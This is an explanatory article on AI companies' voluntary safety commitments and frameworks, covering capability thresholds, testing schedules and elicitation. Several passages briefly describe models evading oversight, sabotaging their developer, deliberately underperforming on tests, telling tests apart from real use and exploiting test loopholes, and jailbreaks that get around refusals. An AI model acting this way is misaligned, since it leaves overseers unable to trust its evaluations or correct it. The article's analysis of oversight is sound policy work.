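# Voluntary commitments by AI companies to limit the risks and uses of their systems

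## What voluntary commitments are and who has made them

A voluntary commitment by an artificial intelligence (AI) company is a public promise to take or avoid certain actions, made when no law required the company to do so. Companies have promised to test their models before release, guard them against theft, publish test results and refuse certain uses. Most of these promises date from 2023 or later, after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had brought the technology to a mass public and while few countries had laws written for it. A commitment still counts as voluntary if the company made it under heavy political pressure, or if a legislature later requires the same of every company.

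Most of the promises concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable built so far. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, so its developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with it.

A developer trains such a model by using software to adjust billions of numbers, step by step, until the model does well at tasks such as predicting the next word of a text. These numbers, called the model weights, can be stored in a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without the developer's controls, such as filters that block requests for help with a weapon. Several commitments therefore treat the theft of weights as a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

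### Where the promises come from

The most detailed promises come from companies acting alone, in published policies called safety frameworks. These set out how a company finds, judges and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published an early and influential one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

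A framework usually centers on if-then commitments, in which a company promises to have stated protections in place if a model reaches a stated threshold. For instance, if tests show that a model could substantially help someone with basic training make a biological weapon, the company will not release it without filters against such requests and tighter security around the weights. People who disagree about when (or whether) models will become that dangerous can still agree on what should happen if they do, and the company pays for the protections only once tests show they are needed. A weakness is that the same company writes the policy, runs most of the tests and can amend the text.

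Industry bodies produce shared guidance for AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It admits only companies that build frontier models, and it publishes technical reports on how to test and secure them. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and its members now include universities, campaign groups and news organisations. In 2023 it issued guidance on releasing large models safely and a framework for AI-generated media. A company can belong to such a body without adopting everything it publishes.

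Companies negotiate other commitments with a government. The government sets a deadline, provides an audience and implicitly threatens legislation, and no signatory can change the text alone. But the government can lose interest, especially after an election.

### The main documents

The first of the big negotiated texts came on 21 July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names seven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September the White House added Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability, and Apple joined in July 2024, which made sixteen. The full text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, contains eight promises:

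1. To have staff and outside experts red-team new models (that is, try to make them cause or assist harm) before major releases. The areas to cover include biological, chemical and cyber risks, a model's capacity to copy itself, and bias.
2. To share information with other companies and with governments about dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
3. To protect unreleased model weights from outside attackers and from insiders, partly by limiting access to people whose jobs require it.
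4. To reward outsiders who find and report flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes.
5. To give people ways to recognise AI-generated sound and images, such as a watermark.
6. To publish a report on the abilities, limits and appropriate uses of each significant new model.
7. To prioritise research on risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. To build frontier systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

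The eighth commitment doesn't restrict the companies, because it describes what they already hoped to sell. The companies would have to do real work to meet the others, but none requires them to withhold a model, whatever the test results.

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul that the British and South Korean governments hosted. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI; a few more joined later. Besides American companies, the signatories included companies from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that stated the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also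 promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds, a promise that some have since weakened. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were among those that published their first frameworks around the Paris deadline.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed a set of safety commitments under the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a state-backed industry body. These overlap heavily with Western commitments on red-teaming, security, and openness about what models can and cannot do. Because the alliance is close to both industry and government, it is hard to tell whether the commitments are industry guidance or a government request.

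The White House returned to voluntary commitments on 29 September 2026, when Donald Trump announced an accord with leading AI companies. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the executives who signed with him: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. The accord centres on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", and his descriptions of how it would work varied. He said the companies would "self-police" or, as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, that they would be "policing each other". These arrangements differ because a rival has an incentive to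 report a breach that the company itself may prefer to keep quiet.

### The Dumfries House Principles

An even newer text does not fit neatly into any of these categories. In September 2026 King Charles III convened talks with AI leaders at Dumfries House, a Scottish estate. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private talks on international affairs, ran the meeting and on 4 December published ten principles that grew out of it. Companies helped with the wording.

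Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) gives the headline wording of all ten principles. The first is a belief that AI is "an essential engine of human progress". Others call for prudence at the frontier, AI that serves human beings and the environment, power that is held accountable, and human accountability "where stakes are ultimate". The principles cover both the digital and the physical world. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and it should expand fulfilling work and education.

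Probably no company signed the Dumfries House Principles in the ordinary sense. Thesis9 writes of companies that "have put their names to" the principles, but Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, describes a five-page document with no list of signatories. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* (2026) relays a report by the newsletter AI Weekly that no firm formally signed and that royal sources spoke of "voluntary support". The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) is consistent with that report. It credits "participants from" Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies, along with people from government, universities and charities. It also quotes a senior OpenAI executive, George Osborne, welcoming the result, which is a weaker commitment than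 a company's signature.

Constantin (2026) reports in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* that Ditchley developed the text in confidential talks with the participants. The King acknowledged some disagreement during the drafting, according to Thesis9, but outsiders cannot tell which company asked for which words.

The reports describe promises of human control that vary in strength. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) describes humans as always in control of the technology, but the headline principle is accountability, which is weaker because a hospital director can be accountable for a decision that software made. Some of the details go further. Faisal reports that decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or freedom must stay with a human. Thesis9, drawing on Politico, describes a right to appeal to a human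 when AI plays a part in the gravest decisions, in fields such as health, justice, education and security, though a machine could still decide first.

### How precise a promise can be

KBY Technologies objects that almost any product could meet the principle that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design", because nobody has set a test for it. That seems right, since two people could agree on every fact about a chatbot and still disagree about whether its maker had kept the promise.

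The 2023 White House text includes a firmer kind of commitment, a promise to follow a process. Companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", and the reports should cover safety evaluations, limits on performance and the results of adversarial testing. An outsider can check whether a report exists and has those parts. The wording is still loose, because "significant" is undefined and companies may withhold results on dangerous abilities that they judge irresponsible to disclose. The clause also requires only a report, so a company could publish one showing that its model was dangerous, release the model the same day, and still keep this promise.

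Some commitments set limits that someone can measure, unlike a promise to be honest by design. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (the computing power behind a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods). When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late.

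A numerical commitment can be precise without being strict. A tenfold limit would have been just as measurable but much laxer. Checking a numerical commitment also requires someone who can measure compliance. Outsiders cannot see a company's effective compute, so the public learned of the three-day slip only because Anthropic reported it.

### Why companies promise, and why critics doubt them

The motive that companies most readily admit to is public trust. According to the White House text, they understand that red-teaming is essential for "building successful products" and "ensuring public confidence in AI". Rugaber and colleagues report that the 2026 accord came out of a meeting held to address Americans' fears about the technology, when data centres were drawing opposition from voters in both parties.

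Companies also face pressure from their staff. Skilled researchers are scarce and can leave for a rival, and some care a great deal about what their work is used for. Google published its AI principles in 2018 after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract. Business customers want commitments for more practical reasons. A bank or hospital that buys an AI system has to justify the purchase to its lawyers, and it can give them a system card (the document a developer publishes with a model to report its abilities, limits and safety tests) for their files.

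The motive people argue about most concerns future legislation. The White House presented its 2023 commitments as a "bridge to government action", and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The 2026 accord similarly states that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Companies may be trying out rules that a legislature can then adopt with some knowledge of what works, or they may be giving politicians a reason to wait.

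The commitments alone cannot show which of these aims a company has, because a company with either aim would sign them. Its response to proposed legislation is better evidence, though still ambiguous. OpenAI signed commitments at Seoul in May 2024 and that August opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have legally required written safety protocols for the largest models. Its stated reason was that such rules belong at the federal level. A company could give that reason because it sincerely wanted a federal law or because it expected Congress to do nothing.

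Critics object that these promises leave the decisions with the companies. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the Dumfries House Principles but told the BBC, as reported by Thesis9, that recent cyber-attacks show companies cannot keep acting as though they alone decide what happens. He also criticised governments for offering incentives to attract AI firms while those firms warn about their own products. The principles include no penalty for breaches and no body to monitor compliance. Thesis9 says they could still be useful indirectly, because if a company that welcomed them later removes every way to appeal to a human, campaigners and regulators can quote its words back to it.

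That works better for the clause on appeals than for the one on honesty, and it depends on somebody noticing. KBY Technologies proposes watching for a company that changes a product or policy and cites the principles as its reason. It expects further endorsements in the coming weeks, but these would be easy to make and would reveal little.

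## Which models are covered and which abilities count as dangerous

A company can keep a promise without changing anything if the promise covers none of the models it releases. The two White House texts of 2023 cover different models. The seven companies that signed in July limited their promises to generative models more powerful overall than the industry's best, and listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models a new one would have to surpass. The promises of the eight companies that joined in September covered models more powerful overall than the best one each company had produced itself.

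Suppose a single score could measure how powerful a model is. Company A has released the industry's best model, which scores 100, and Company B's best model scores 70.

| Next release | July wording | September wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A releases a model that scores 105 | Covered | Covered |
| A releases a cheaper model that scores 95 | Not covered | Not covered |
| B releases a model that scores 90 | Not covered | Covered |
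| B releases a model that scores 103, a week after A's 105 | Not covered | Covered |

Under the July wording, company B could improve its models for years without taking on any obligations, as long as they stayed behind company A's. The September signatures would then have had almost no effect, since companies such as Adobe and Salesforce were not competing to build the most powerful general model. The September wording has the opposite fault, because it covers models that are new for the company but weak by industry standards. It is also unclear whether that wording covers a company's first model, which has no predecessor to surpass.

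Neither wording covers A's cheaper model. That is reasonable if A has already tested its 100-point model and puts the same filters on the weaker one, but much less so if A publishes the weaker model's weights, because users can then remove the filters and A cannot recall the copies. The White House texts did not address such releases separately, and their promise to protect weights applied only to unreleased weights.

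Defining covered models by their overall ability can also leave out specialized ones. A program that designs proteins may be useless at conversation but better than every chatbot at an important step in making a weapon. G42, an Emirati company, mentions such biological design tools in its safety framework and adds that there is less research on how to assess them, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

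In Seoul in 2024, the companies used a slightly wider definition that covered general-purpose models that match the most advanced ones, as well as those that exceed them. This makes it harder to leave out a close follower like B. The threshold still rises as the industry's best models improve, so a model far stronger than GPT-4 can now fall outside the definition.

Some signatories have few models of their own that the commitments could cover. Palantir mostly builds software around other companies' models, and Scale AI sells training data and testing. Under the September wording, a company that never trains a generative model is not bound by the promises that depend on one, even if it brings many customers to other companies' models.

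Commitments that take effect only at release also miss some of the dangers. A model that a company uses only internally can help to build its successor, and a thief can copy its weights. The 2023 promises on testing and reporting took effect at release, but version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also covers some unreleased models. It requires periodic risk reports on all the company's public models, plus any internal model that Anthropic judges could pose significantly greater risks, from sabotage or automated research, than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, that includes any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic identifies such a model between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly" greater.

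### How a company builds a threshold

Once a model is covered, the company has to decide what would make it dangerous. The Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, to explain how they chose those thresholds, and to give examples of intolerable situations. They also promised to check whether a model had reached a threshold or was getting close. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine of these as containing capability thresholds, all except those from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia.

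A capability threshold is a level of ability at which stronger protections are supposed to apply. Google DeepMind says it identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets the threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause harm in one of those ways.

Someone with a science degree who wants to start an epidemic can find much of the biology in published papers. Without laboratory experience, though, they would likely fail at the practical steps, and most experts who could explain what went wrong would refuse to help. A model that could stand in for the expert would remove that obstacle. The threshold should therefore be something like "helps a novice succeed at the laboratory work" rather than "knows microbiology", which would cover every good study aid.

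The company then needs evidence that a particular model has the ability. In an uplift trial, novices attempt the same task with and without the model, and researchers compare the results. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it released in early 2025, using uplift trials, tests of whether the model could automate part of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about biological research. This evidence is all indirect, because it would be unethical to have people try to make a biological weapon with the model's help.

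Indirect evidence leaves doubt about whether a model meets a threshold, and the rule for handling that doubt can matter as much as the threshold itself. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, uses "High" for abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm and "Critical" for those that could create entirely new ones. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity for a model called Astra. By 1 September, it had run more evaluations and concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person directing each step.

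So for more than three weeks, whether Astra had crossed the threshold depended on who had the burden of proof. A company that acts when it can't rule out an ability will act earlier, and more often needlessly, than one that waits for the ability to be demonstrated. In October 2024 Anthropic took the more cautious approach by requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. That rule is demanding on paper, but Anthropic itself judges whether its case succeeds.

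### Where seven companies draw their lines

The table gives Anthropic's policy as of July 2026, OpenAI's as of April 2025, and the other frameworks as of December 2025. Anthropic's was still current on 2 December 2026, when the company listed version 3.4 as the latest. OpenAI's may soon be replaced. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting it after Astra neared the Critical cyber threshold.

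| Company and framework | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a weapon; separately, replaces the rare experts needed to develop a new one | No threshold | Can replace all the company's researchers, or AI progress doubles | Has enough trust, access and skill that serious sabotage is plausible |
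| OpenAI, version 2 | High: meaningfully helps a novice create a known threat. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or does the engineering unaided | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided | High: worth a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: fully automated self-improvement | Research areas, no threshold |
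| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or automates the work of any Google AI research team | Could evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out serious loss of control |
| Meta | Spreads known weapons to less skilled actors, or high-impact or new ones to skilled groups | Breaks into a well-protected corporate network unaided, among other outcomes | No threshold | No threshold |
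| Microsoft | High: helps an expert with a new threat, or a person with scientific training with a known one | Significantly helps with highly disruptive attacks | Expert-level autonomous work, including AI research | Partly covered under autonomy |
| Amazon | Guides malicious actors in developing and using weapons | Lets a moderately skilled attacker find and exploit valuable new flaws | Fully automates the development of frontier models | No threshold |
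| xAI | Must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | Same limit | No threshold | Must be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases in a test |

Most of the biological thresholds depend on how much training the user has. Anthropic gives the example of an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses "novice" for anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Microsoft reserves its Critical level for models that significantly lower the barriers for someone with low skill. But the companies use different baselines to judge how much a model helps the user. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. In its threshold for new weapons, Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI.

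Meta measures whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. If a rival had already published a model that could coach a novice through making a known weapon, a Meta model with the same ability would cross OpenAI's threshold, because no such tool existed in 2021. It might not cross Meta's, because the ability would no longer be unique. Meta's approach has some justification, since withholding a model does little good if people can download an equally helpful one. But if several companies reason this way, each can match the others without any of them ever crossing a threshold.

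xAI's line measures something different again. Every other company in the table asks what a model can do, usually before filters and refusals come into play. xAI's limit on answers concerns what the model does when somebody asks. A model that could design a pathogen but refused 96 requests in 100 would meet xAI's limit and cross OpenAI's threshold. The advantage is that anyone with the same list of questions can check the number. The number is also less reassuring than it looks: if a model answered 1 restricted query in 20 at random, a person who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

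The two companies with the most detailed frameworks disagree about whether to set a threshold for cyberattack. OpenAI has put Astra at its highest level, while Anthropic's policy sets none, although the version it replaced in February 2026 covered cyber operations to some extent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, called it "odd, even now, to exclude cyber risks from the core threat models". He accepted the argument that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough on its own, but thought Anthropic needed to deal with the risk in practice. That argument seems right to me only if "catastrophic" is read as narrowly as Anthropic defines it, as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, which most cyberattacks would not meet.

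Companies disagree most about loss of control, meaning a model that acts against its developer's wishes in ways the developer can't stop. Anthropic's threshold depends partly on how people use the model, so a system below the threshold could cross it once the company gives it access to sensitive assets. OpenAI has no threshold for loss of control. Its 2025 framework update lists long-range autonomy, self-replication, deliberate underperformance on tests and the undermining of safeguards as areas for further research. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post critical of that update, points out that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment, so a model with goals of its own but modest hacking skills would trigger none.

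### Anthropic's two tests for automated research

Anthropic worries that automated AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers, before anyone has prepared for them. A model meets the company's threshold if it passes either of two tests.

To meet the substitution test, Anthropic's models would have to be able to do the work of all the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five.

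The acceleration test has three conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. The baseline is either the rate it would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher. Second, it must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Third, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

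In Anthropic's example, a baseline year of progress brings 3 times the computing power and a 3-fold improvement in how efficiently software uses it, which together give 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective scale. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one. Because each year's gain multiplies the last, the effective scale grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, rather than the 18 that doubling 9 would give.

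If AI speeds up only software, and computing power still grows 3-fold because factories and power stations take time to build, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold for effective scale to grow 81-fold. That is three years of software progress in one year. If AI only doubled the pace of software progress, efficiency would improve 9-fold and effective scale would grow 27-fold, which is one and a half times the baseline rate. This is one reason Anthropic distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling its researchers' productivity.

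The bar also depends heavily on the baseline. If Anthropic had once sustained 12-fold yearly growth without much help from AI, the bar in the example would rise from 81 to 144.

Anthropic has changed this threshold repeatedly. In March 2025 it had two levels, the lower of which was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it liked. Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of the policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold. The row on sabotage partly replaces it, since reaching the lower level would have required Anthropic to explain how it was dealing with misaligned models.

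Under Anthropic's July 2026 revision, AI that doubles the rate of progress does not meet the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown elsewhere. For example, progress from every source except AI might slow until effective scale grows 3-fold a year instead of 9-fold, and AI tools might then restore 9-fold growth, which amounts to two 3-fold increases a year rather than one. Anthropic decided not to count this case because the slowdown might go on cancelling out the help from AI. It wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

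By then the company was close to the threshold. In August its risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, though SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident than before that it had not met the threshold. METR examined an unredacted copy, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report. In the example above, that would be about 76-fold growth, compared with a threshold of 81. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

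On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said that it believed this model did not meet the threshold, though it called that view uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other a trend.

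The word "expect" in the acceleration test made this possible, and there is a good reason for it. Benchmark results show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waits for them may act too late. Anthropic admitted in a filing on 2 November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. But relying on forecasts leaves outsiders with even less to check. In the filing, Anthropic does not specify which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

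### Capability thresholds and risk tolerance

Most companies responded to the Seoul promise by describing abilities, which the text allowed. But an ability is only one part of a risk. Two companies with identical capability thresholds could have very different risk tolerances, meaning the most risk each will accept.

Suppose ten people a year would try to use a model to carry out an attack, and its help would raise each person's chance of success by one percentage point. Without filters, the model would add an average of one successful attack every ten years. With filters that stop 99 in 100 attempts, it would add one every thousand years. The model's ability is the same in both cases, so a company can use a capability threshold to decide whether it needs filters, but not to decide whether one added attack every thousand years is acceptable.

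The acceptable probability of an attack depends on how bad it would be, so a usable risk tolerance has to specify both probability and severity. A 1 in 100 yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people means an average of 0.1 deaths a year. A 1 in a million yearly chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people means an average of 10. If a company promised only to keep the probability of a serious incident below 1 in 1,000 a year, it would have to reduce the accident risk but could accept the pandemic risk, which is a hundred times worse on average. A company also couldn't guarantee that it would avoid any incident that could kill a million people, because no developer can reduce the probability to zero.

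Other industries set numerical limits on the risk of catastrophe. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can work with that figure because they know how often many individual parts fail. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, so any probability they gave today would rest heavily on expert guesses.

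Even so, several companies have specified how severe the harms they have in mind are. OpenAI's framework concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's 2025 framework focused on events that could kill more than a hundred people or cost over a billion dollars. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19. None of the seven frameworks in the table pairs such a figure with the highest probability the company would accept. xAI's figure of 1 in 20 looks the most like such a probability, but it measures how often a model answers questions, and nobody has shown how that translates into a chance of mass death. Partly for this reason, SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates these frameworks, scores companies on risk tolerance separately.

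Anthropic has moved away from a fixed limit on risk. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, without defining "acceptable". Under the current policy, it explains in each risk report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and it may consider the risks that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic is now franker about how companies decide, but the risk it will accept can grow as the benefits grow, or as its competitors become more reckless, without any change to the policy's text.

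### How exact a threshold should be

Anthropic's experience with its first policy supports flexible wording. In the 2023 text, the company promised evaluations every three months, a safety buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute, and a fixed share of computing power for drawing out a model's full abilities. A year later, Anthropic reported that testing every three months had led its teams to run tests often when they should have been improving them. It could not confidently establish the sixfold buffer with its methods. It had also replaced some tasks in its autonomy tests with ones it considered better, and then had to work out whether the policy permitted that.

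The science of testing AI models is young, so a company that fixes its test years in advance may end up measuring an ability that no longer matters or missing a danger nobody had thought of. Microsoft gives a similar reason for its qualitative thresholds, saying that methods for assessing frontier models are still developing.

However, a flexible threshold is hard for anyone outside the company that set it to apply. "Significantly help" could mean that a novice succeeds twice as often or ten times as often, and a company with a model ready for release has a reason to prefer the higher figure. Anthropic acknowledges that one company's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and its preferred solution is for third parties to judge the arguments.

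METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on some non-public information, found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR had much deeper access that autumn for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR also found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. More disclosure would let readers argue about the threshold on equal terms with the company, but they might still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed it.

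The argument for flexibility is much stronger for tests than for thresholds. A company can adopt a better test of whether novices succeed in the laboratory without changing its definition of how much success is too much. Anthropic changed the definition of its automated-research threshold three times between February and July 2026, as its models were approaching it. The July change made the threshold harder to cross in at least one situation. In its November filing, however, the company declared the threshold met while its evidence from current models was still ambiguous. That counts against the cynical view that a company that rewrites its own threshold will keep finding reasons why it hasn't crossed it.

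Anthropic also suggests a compromise in its policy, saying that it might add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research, with less demanding protections. Version 3.4 of the policy contains no such threshold. One candidate would be the share of experiments that models design and run without human help, which an auditor could calculate from a company's logs.

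## Testing, safeguards and protection of model weights

A capability threshold reduces risk only if the company tests its model in time and has protections ready when the model crosses the threshold. A company can test a model partway through training, at the end of training, just before release, and each time it improves the product. Companies promise different combinations of these tests.

The table shows what starts a new round of testing. The first entry for Anthropic describes the rule the company replaced in February 2026, and the second describes its current policy. The other entries come from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and describe policies as of December 2025.

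| Company | What starts a new round |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic, old rule | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Public release of a "significantly more capable" model; otherwise a risk report every three to six months |
| OpenAI | Every frontier model it releases, internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, and major changes in how it offers an existing model |
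| Google DeepMind | The first release of a new frontier model, then any version with meaningful new abilities |
| Microsoft | During and after the main stage of training, before release, and at least every six months |
| Amazon | During training, before release and before major updates |
| Meta | An early saved copy of the model, with deeper tests if it does well |
| Naver | Every three months as a goal, or sooner after a sixfold gain in performance |
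| G42 | Throughout a model's life, with deeper tests if early ones cannot rule out a dangerous ability |
| Magic | A score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public test of programming |

METR found no commitment on the timing of tests in the frameworks of Cohere, Nvidia and xAI.

Anthropic's old rule had the advantage that testing would speed up when progress did. If effective compute grew 9-fold a year, it would take about seven and a half months to grow 4-fold, so the six-month limit would come first. At 81-fold growth a year, Anthropic's example of doubled progress, the 4-fold trigger would come first, after less than four months. Naver's second trigger would almost never matter, because a model would have to improve sixfold in under three months to set it off, a rate of more than 1,296-fold a year.

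Anthropic's current policy has no such number. If effective compute grew 81-fold a year, it would rise 9-fold between two risk reports published six months apart. Whether Anthropic publishes anything in between depends on its own view of which models are significantly stronger or riskier.

G42 and Magic, two smaller developers, use cheap tests to decide whether they need more expensive ones. G42 presumes that its model is below a threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that is definitely below it. This saves a small company a lot of duplicated work, and it's reasonable as long as the benchmarks measure the right capabilities. Magic must add a full set of dangerous-capability tests to its policy if its model passes a set programming score. This trigger is harder to defend, because a programming score is weak evidence of whether a model can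 help with a biological weapon.

### How hard the testers try

The result of a test depends on how much effort the testers put into drawing out what the model can do, which researchers call elicitation. A company usually trains its model to refuse dangerous requests. If testers ask that version how to grow a pathogen and it refuses, they learn very little about whether it could have given a correct answer. Someone who later finds a way around the refusals (a jailbreak) may get a full answer.

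Testers work with a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. They may also fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of relevant examples) and connect it to scaffolding, software that lets a model use tools, make plans and retry failed steps. OpenAI's framework calls for testing with the model's most capable settings, a negligible rate of refusals and the best scaffolding available. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. Microsoft's tests include setups in which several copies of the model work together. G42 says it may test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages, because tests in English could miss some of their abilities.

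The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy set the effort for elicitation at 1% of the computing power used for the model, which would be $1 million for a training run with $100 million in computing costs. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the figure with a requirement to match the efforts it expects from potential attackers. In principle that is a better rule, because a lone amateur can't spend $1 million and a government can spend far more, but it also gives a company in a hurry more room to decide that it has done enough. Five of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, those of Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and Nvidia, contained no commitment on elicitation.

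Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, that testing before release has become less reliable. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A company could therefore keep to the testing schedule and budget it promised and still underestimate the model's risks.

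The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on running these tests, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), says that methods vary greatly in the resources they use and the strength of their evidence. A set of multiple-choice questions might take an afternoon, while a study of novices in a laboratory might take months. Developers choose between methods based partly on cost, the abilities they expect and where they plan to release the model. The guidance starts from threat modelling, in which experts work out how an attack would unfold and which steps a model could make easier. This helps a company avoid testing whatever is easy to test. The Forum describes the document as a snapshot of practice across the field, not an account of any one company's methods, so readers cannot use it to check whether a particular member tests this way.

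### What outside testers get

Companies usually assess first whether a model has a dangerous ability, and then whether their safeguards stop people from using that ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third Party Assessments* (2025) explains that outsiders can help with both by confirming a company's results, bringing independent methods and supplying expertise the company lacks. The Forum recommends such assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the choice with the developer.

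How much outside testers can learn about a model depends on the kind of access and the amount of time the company gives them. Testers who can use only the finished product can test its filters, but can't easily tell whether a model that refuses a dangerous request is able to fulfil it. To measure dangerous abilities, they need a version that rarely refuses and has no filters. In five days, a team could probably repeat some of the company's own tests, but it would struggle to design and run new ones and investigate unexpected results.

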